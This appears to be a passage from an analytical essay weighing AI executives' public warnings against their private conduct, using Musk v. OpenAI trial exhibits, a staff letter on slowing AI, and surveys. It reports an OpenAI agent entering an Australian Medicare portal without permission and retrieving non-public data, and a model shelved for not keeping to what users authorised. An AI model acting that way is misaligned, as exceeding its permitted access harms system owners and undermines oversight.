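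Public pessimism from AI executives is weaker evidence of what they believe than it would be in most industries. A tobacco executive who said that cigarettes caused cancer would have given smokers a reason to stop buying them, but an AI executive who says that his next model could take over the internet is also telling investors how capable it is. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Amodei published his essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The warning did not visibly deter investors, who still ordered far more shares than were on offer. A leader's offer to give something up is therefore better evidence of his beliefs than the severity of his warnings.

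### What the Musk trial disclosed

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and later sued it, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, had abandoned its original nonprofit mission. The case went to a jury in the spring of 2026, and the exhibits included emails between the founders and pages from Brockman's private journal.

One of the earliest exhibits The Verge (2026) lists is a June 2015 exchange in which Altman sent Musk a five-part plan for an AI lab. Altman had already warned about AI publicly that February, when he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

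Brockman's journal is more revealing, but about money and control. In September 2017, while Musk's terms for the company's future were under consideration, he wrote that this was their only chance to get away from Musk. He then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting the terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". On 6 November he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, according to Fortune (2026). Brockman wrote afterwards that it was hard to say they were committed to the nonprofit if their position might be different three months later.

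OpenAI still publicly described itself as it had in its 2015 founding announcement, as a nonprofit with no need to make a financial return. The journal shows that at least one founder was privately thinking about a very large return. He may still have cared about the mission, since a person can want both safe AI and a billion dollars.

*What Will Take Me To $1B?* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion just days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, whereas Fortune dates the question to some weeks before the November meeting. Both can be right if the founders had also reassured Musk in September. If they reassured him only in November, the question is evidence of a motive but not of a lie. The November note is stronger evidence, because in it Brockman was considering whether the assurance was true.

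Even that note can be read innocently, because someone who worries in his diary about making a promise he may not keep could be trying to avoid misleading anyone rather than planning to do so. Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan (2026), in *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). The disputed assurance was also made privately to one donor, so it is evidence of how candid the founders were with Musk more than with the public.

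As in the mortgage cases, the litigants chose which documents to use as evidence. Musk's lawyers needed evidence of a broken promise about the nonprofit and had little reason to look for messages in which OpenAI's staff sounded frightened of AI. OpenAI's lawyers wanted to show that Musk had motives of his own. In the second week of the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) reported that both sides seemed to be losing the moral high ground. If few of the exhibits discuss catastrophe, that is weak evidence that the founders seldom discussed it.

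### The Medicare portal

Concealment of a particular event is easier to test, because a researcher can compare the date a company learned of it with the date it first told anyone. OpenAI's intrusion into an Australian government website is a good case because the government later tabled almost 100 pages of correspondence about it in parliament. The main dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

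| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gets into a Medicare statistics portal without permission and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails a government inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Government staff find the e-mail in a daily check |
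| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the intrusion to 18 July, but the tabled documents date it a month earlier. The delay between the intrusion and the e-mail was therefore 83 days.

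OpenAI may not have known about the incident for most of that time. The company said it found the incident through a review it began after the July attack on Hugging Face (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. If OpenAI didn't know about the incident, it wasn't concealing it, though it may be at fault for not looking sooner.

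The 29 days from 12 August to 10 September are harder to defend, because by then OpenAI had a written record. The staff may have been checking the facts or working through a long list of incidents, but they may also have been in no hurry to report an embarrassing one. Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)), and he called the way OpenAI had given notice unacceptable.

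The e-mail's wording was also favorable to OpenAI. The company reported a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had identified. It disclosed that the model had used it to read files, but a reader could easily have mistaken the message for an ordinary tip about a badly protected server. Officials were not confident that they understood what the agent had been doing until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September.

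Still, OpenAI's conduct differed from the tobacco companies' denials. It reported an intrusion that the government's own systems had missed, when it could have said nothing and had a fair chance of never being found out. It found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and ministers agreed that the damage was minor. The tip-off inbox is a normal place to report a security flaw, and the government caused some of the later delay. The messages show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the incident before they were ready.

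On this evidence, OpenAI probably disclosed the facts slowly and in rather soft terms, and did not try to hide them. Two further records could change that judgment. The first is any public statement OpenAI made between 12 August and 10 September about how far its agents had strayed. If someone who had read the security team's record said that no government system was involved, that would be a knowing denial. The second is a list of everyone else affected by the incidents in the review, with the date OpenAI told each of them. If it told large customers within days but others only after a month, the need to check the facts would be a poor excuse for the delay.

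### Findings that stopped a release

Internal findings have sometimes cost AI companies money. In September 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised. Cigarette makers, by contrast, kept selling their main product for decades after their chemists had identified carcinogens in it. Meta's delay of Muse also contrasts with the cigarette makers' conduct, as does Amodei's statement that Anthropic had suffered incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe.

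These decisions show that a bad test result can reach people with the power to act on it. They are weaker evidence of what those people believed about catastrophe. After the July attack, a company that released a model known to exceed its instructions would have risked lawsuits, angry customers and new laws. An executive who thought talk of extinction was nonsense could have shelved the model for those reasons alone.

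Outsiders also don't know how often companies release products despite worrying results. Suppose a company's tests raise ten serious warnings in a year and it delays a product three times. If it publicises only the delays, it will look more careful than it is. The Australian case came to light partly because another government's agency was involved. An incident that stayed on a company's own computers might never become public.

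Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading AI developers' claims about safety and security are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies held substantial non-public information about the risks of their systems, had only weak obligations to share it with governments, and had broad confidentiality agreements that stopped staff from voicing their concerns. The small number of disclosed records is therefore not evidence that the companies have little to disclose.

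Amodei wants companies to admit evaluators, who could fill part of this gap if they recorded every serious warning and what managers did about it. Anthropic had begun working with some by November. Altman's promise to do the same is mildly reassuring, because a company that knew its files contradicted its public statements would have a reason to keep evaluators out. How reassuring it is depends on whether the evaluators can publish their findings without the company's permission.

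### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list of signatories made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir, has 1,134 entries.

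| Employer | Signatories | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

These numbers do not show what share of each company's staff is concerned. Google employs far more people than Anthropic, and most Google employees do not work on AI. The list also does not show whether the people who didn't sign disagreed, had not seen the letter on its first day or preferred to stay out of politics.

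The letter had support from company leaders. Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and OpenAI also endorsed the effort, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Employees who sign what their boss has signed take little risk, so the signature is weaker evidence of their views than a resignation would be. Yet 267 people, almost a quarter of the signatories, signed anonymously. Some of them probably thought that being named would harm them, though others may just value their privacy.

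The request was modest enough for people with very different beliefs to sign. Seventy signatories added public comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely but the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, signed the same request as hundreds of colleagues who stayed.

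The letter is good evidence that more than a thousand people inside the companies, including senior staff, worry enough about the pace of AI to act on it. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, wrote of "unprecedented social and safety risks" seven weeks before Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. Their statements are compatible, since Zhao asked only for the ability to slow down, but Zhao sounded more worried than Zuckerberg.

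Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote in a comment that most industry leaders thought it uncomfortably likely that things could go terribly wrong. He did not explain how he knew. If he meant only leaders who have said the same in public, his comment reveals nothing they had kept private. If he also meant leaders who reassure the public, someone would need to find out which ones.

### What a survey would have to separate

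To find out whether AI company staff are more or less worried than outside experts, researchers would have to ask both groups the same question about the chance of a catastrophe, anonymously and at the same time. An ordinary survey of AI experts doesn't separate the two groups well, because many academics have worked for the companies, receive money from them or hope to join them. The signatories of the July letter did not give probabilities.

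An average could also hide disagreement among a company's staff. Optimists join AI companies to build the product, but some very worried people join to make it safer. Suppose that half of a company's staff put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other half at 30%. Their average would be 16%, the same as for a group of outside experts who all said 16%. Researchers would need the full spread of answers, broken down by job.

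If staff gave clearly lower probabilities than outsiders, they might know about safeguards that outsiders have not seen, or they might have talked themselves into confidence. As with the Alberta engineers, surveying people before and after they took the job would help tell these explanations apart, especially if only some of them had received valuable shares between the surveys.

### Four readings of the same behaviour

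An AI leader who warns of disaster while building the technology may be sincerely concerned, or sincerely optimistic because optimism pays. His warnings may also help his business. He may believe that his company builds AI more safely than whoever would take its place. More than one of these can be true of the same person, and researchers would look for different evidence for each.

| Reading | Evidence that would favour it | Evidence against it |
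|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | Leaders sound as worried in private as in public, and accept large losses when tests go badly | Private messages that mock the danger |
| Optimism shaped by reward | Staff become more confident as their stake grows, and explain warnings away | Confidence that does not change with the stake |
| Alarm that serves business | Plans that tie warnings to sales or to rules that would hurt rivals | The same warnings when they hurt the company |
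| The safer builder | Leaders seriously consider whether the company does more harm than good, and decide in advance what would make them stop | Conditions for stopping that loosen when they start to bind |

There is good evidence that some of the concern about AI predates the financial stakes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of November 2026, Amodei recalls working on the risks of AI in 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canada's parliament that it was demonstrably false that fear of extinction was a corporate publicity stunt, because the field's concern went back decades (transcript on openparliament.ca). He allowed that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but thought they were scared of what they were a few years from building.

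Business motives could still influence how leaders act on a sincere, long-held fear. Quartz described an essay that Amodei published in January 2026 as partly "a positioning statement". Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that the public should be deeply suspicious of AI companies that ask for new rules while seeking exemptions from competition law (Mediafax's *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI*). He named no company, but Anthropic had sought permission to work with its rivals on slowing some kinds of development. An agreement among competitors to slow down can protect the leading company as well as the public. Amodei wrote that coordinating the pace of development would let companies do vital safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

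saanyaojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, offers a useful reply, that Amodei argued for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept doing so as Anthropic caught up and took the lead. This counts against the idea that he discovered the danger once he had a lead to protect. It is less help on the question of slowing down, where his view did change. He thinks that proposals to pause or slow AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from the delay. That is a reasonable argument, but a strategist would also have waited until his company was in front.

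Anthropic has so far offered to give up little on its own. In the November essay Amodei promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to a driver lost in fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Over six generations of models, the number Häggström uses to illustrate the problem, the waiting periods would add up to 84 days. Amodei calls the promise a first small step, and a company that waited much longer alone might lose its place to a rival. The offer is consistent with sincere concern, but the delay is so short that a company with no concern could make the same offer.

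Optimism shaped by reward may be hard to see in people who talk freely about catastrophe. It would show up in narrower judgments, such as how well the company's safeguards work or how small the risk can become with care. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Zuckerberg thinks that customers and lawsuits will push companies towards safety. Each belief lets its holder continue profitable work, which is a reason to check it carefully but not evidence that it is false.

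The belief that one's own company is the safer builder deserves the same scrutiny. Amodei argues that Anthropic makes AI less dangerous overall because rivals copy its safety practices, but he admits that a company at the front also speeds up the whole field. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without a company, its example lowers that chance by 4 percentage points, and the extra competition raises it by 3. The company then reduces the risk to 19%. If the competition adds 5 points instead, the company raises the risk to 21%, so an error of 2 points changes whether it should continue or stop. Preparing for 15 minutes moved the debaters' estimates by more than 2 points.

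Nobody can observe the world in which the company was never founded, so its leaders get even less corrective feedback than the Canadian financial advisers did. Their belief that they are safer builders is also flattering, and it justifies an extremely valuable business. A sincere person could most easily go wrong under these conditions, and leaders who held this belief would keep building whether or not it was correct.

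Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The company could make this promise testable by publishing, before the results are in, which findings would change its mind. Records of past decisions would also help, particularly records of any meeting where its leaders discussed stopping that show what evidence they had and whether anyone argued for it.
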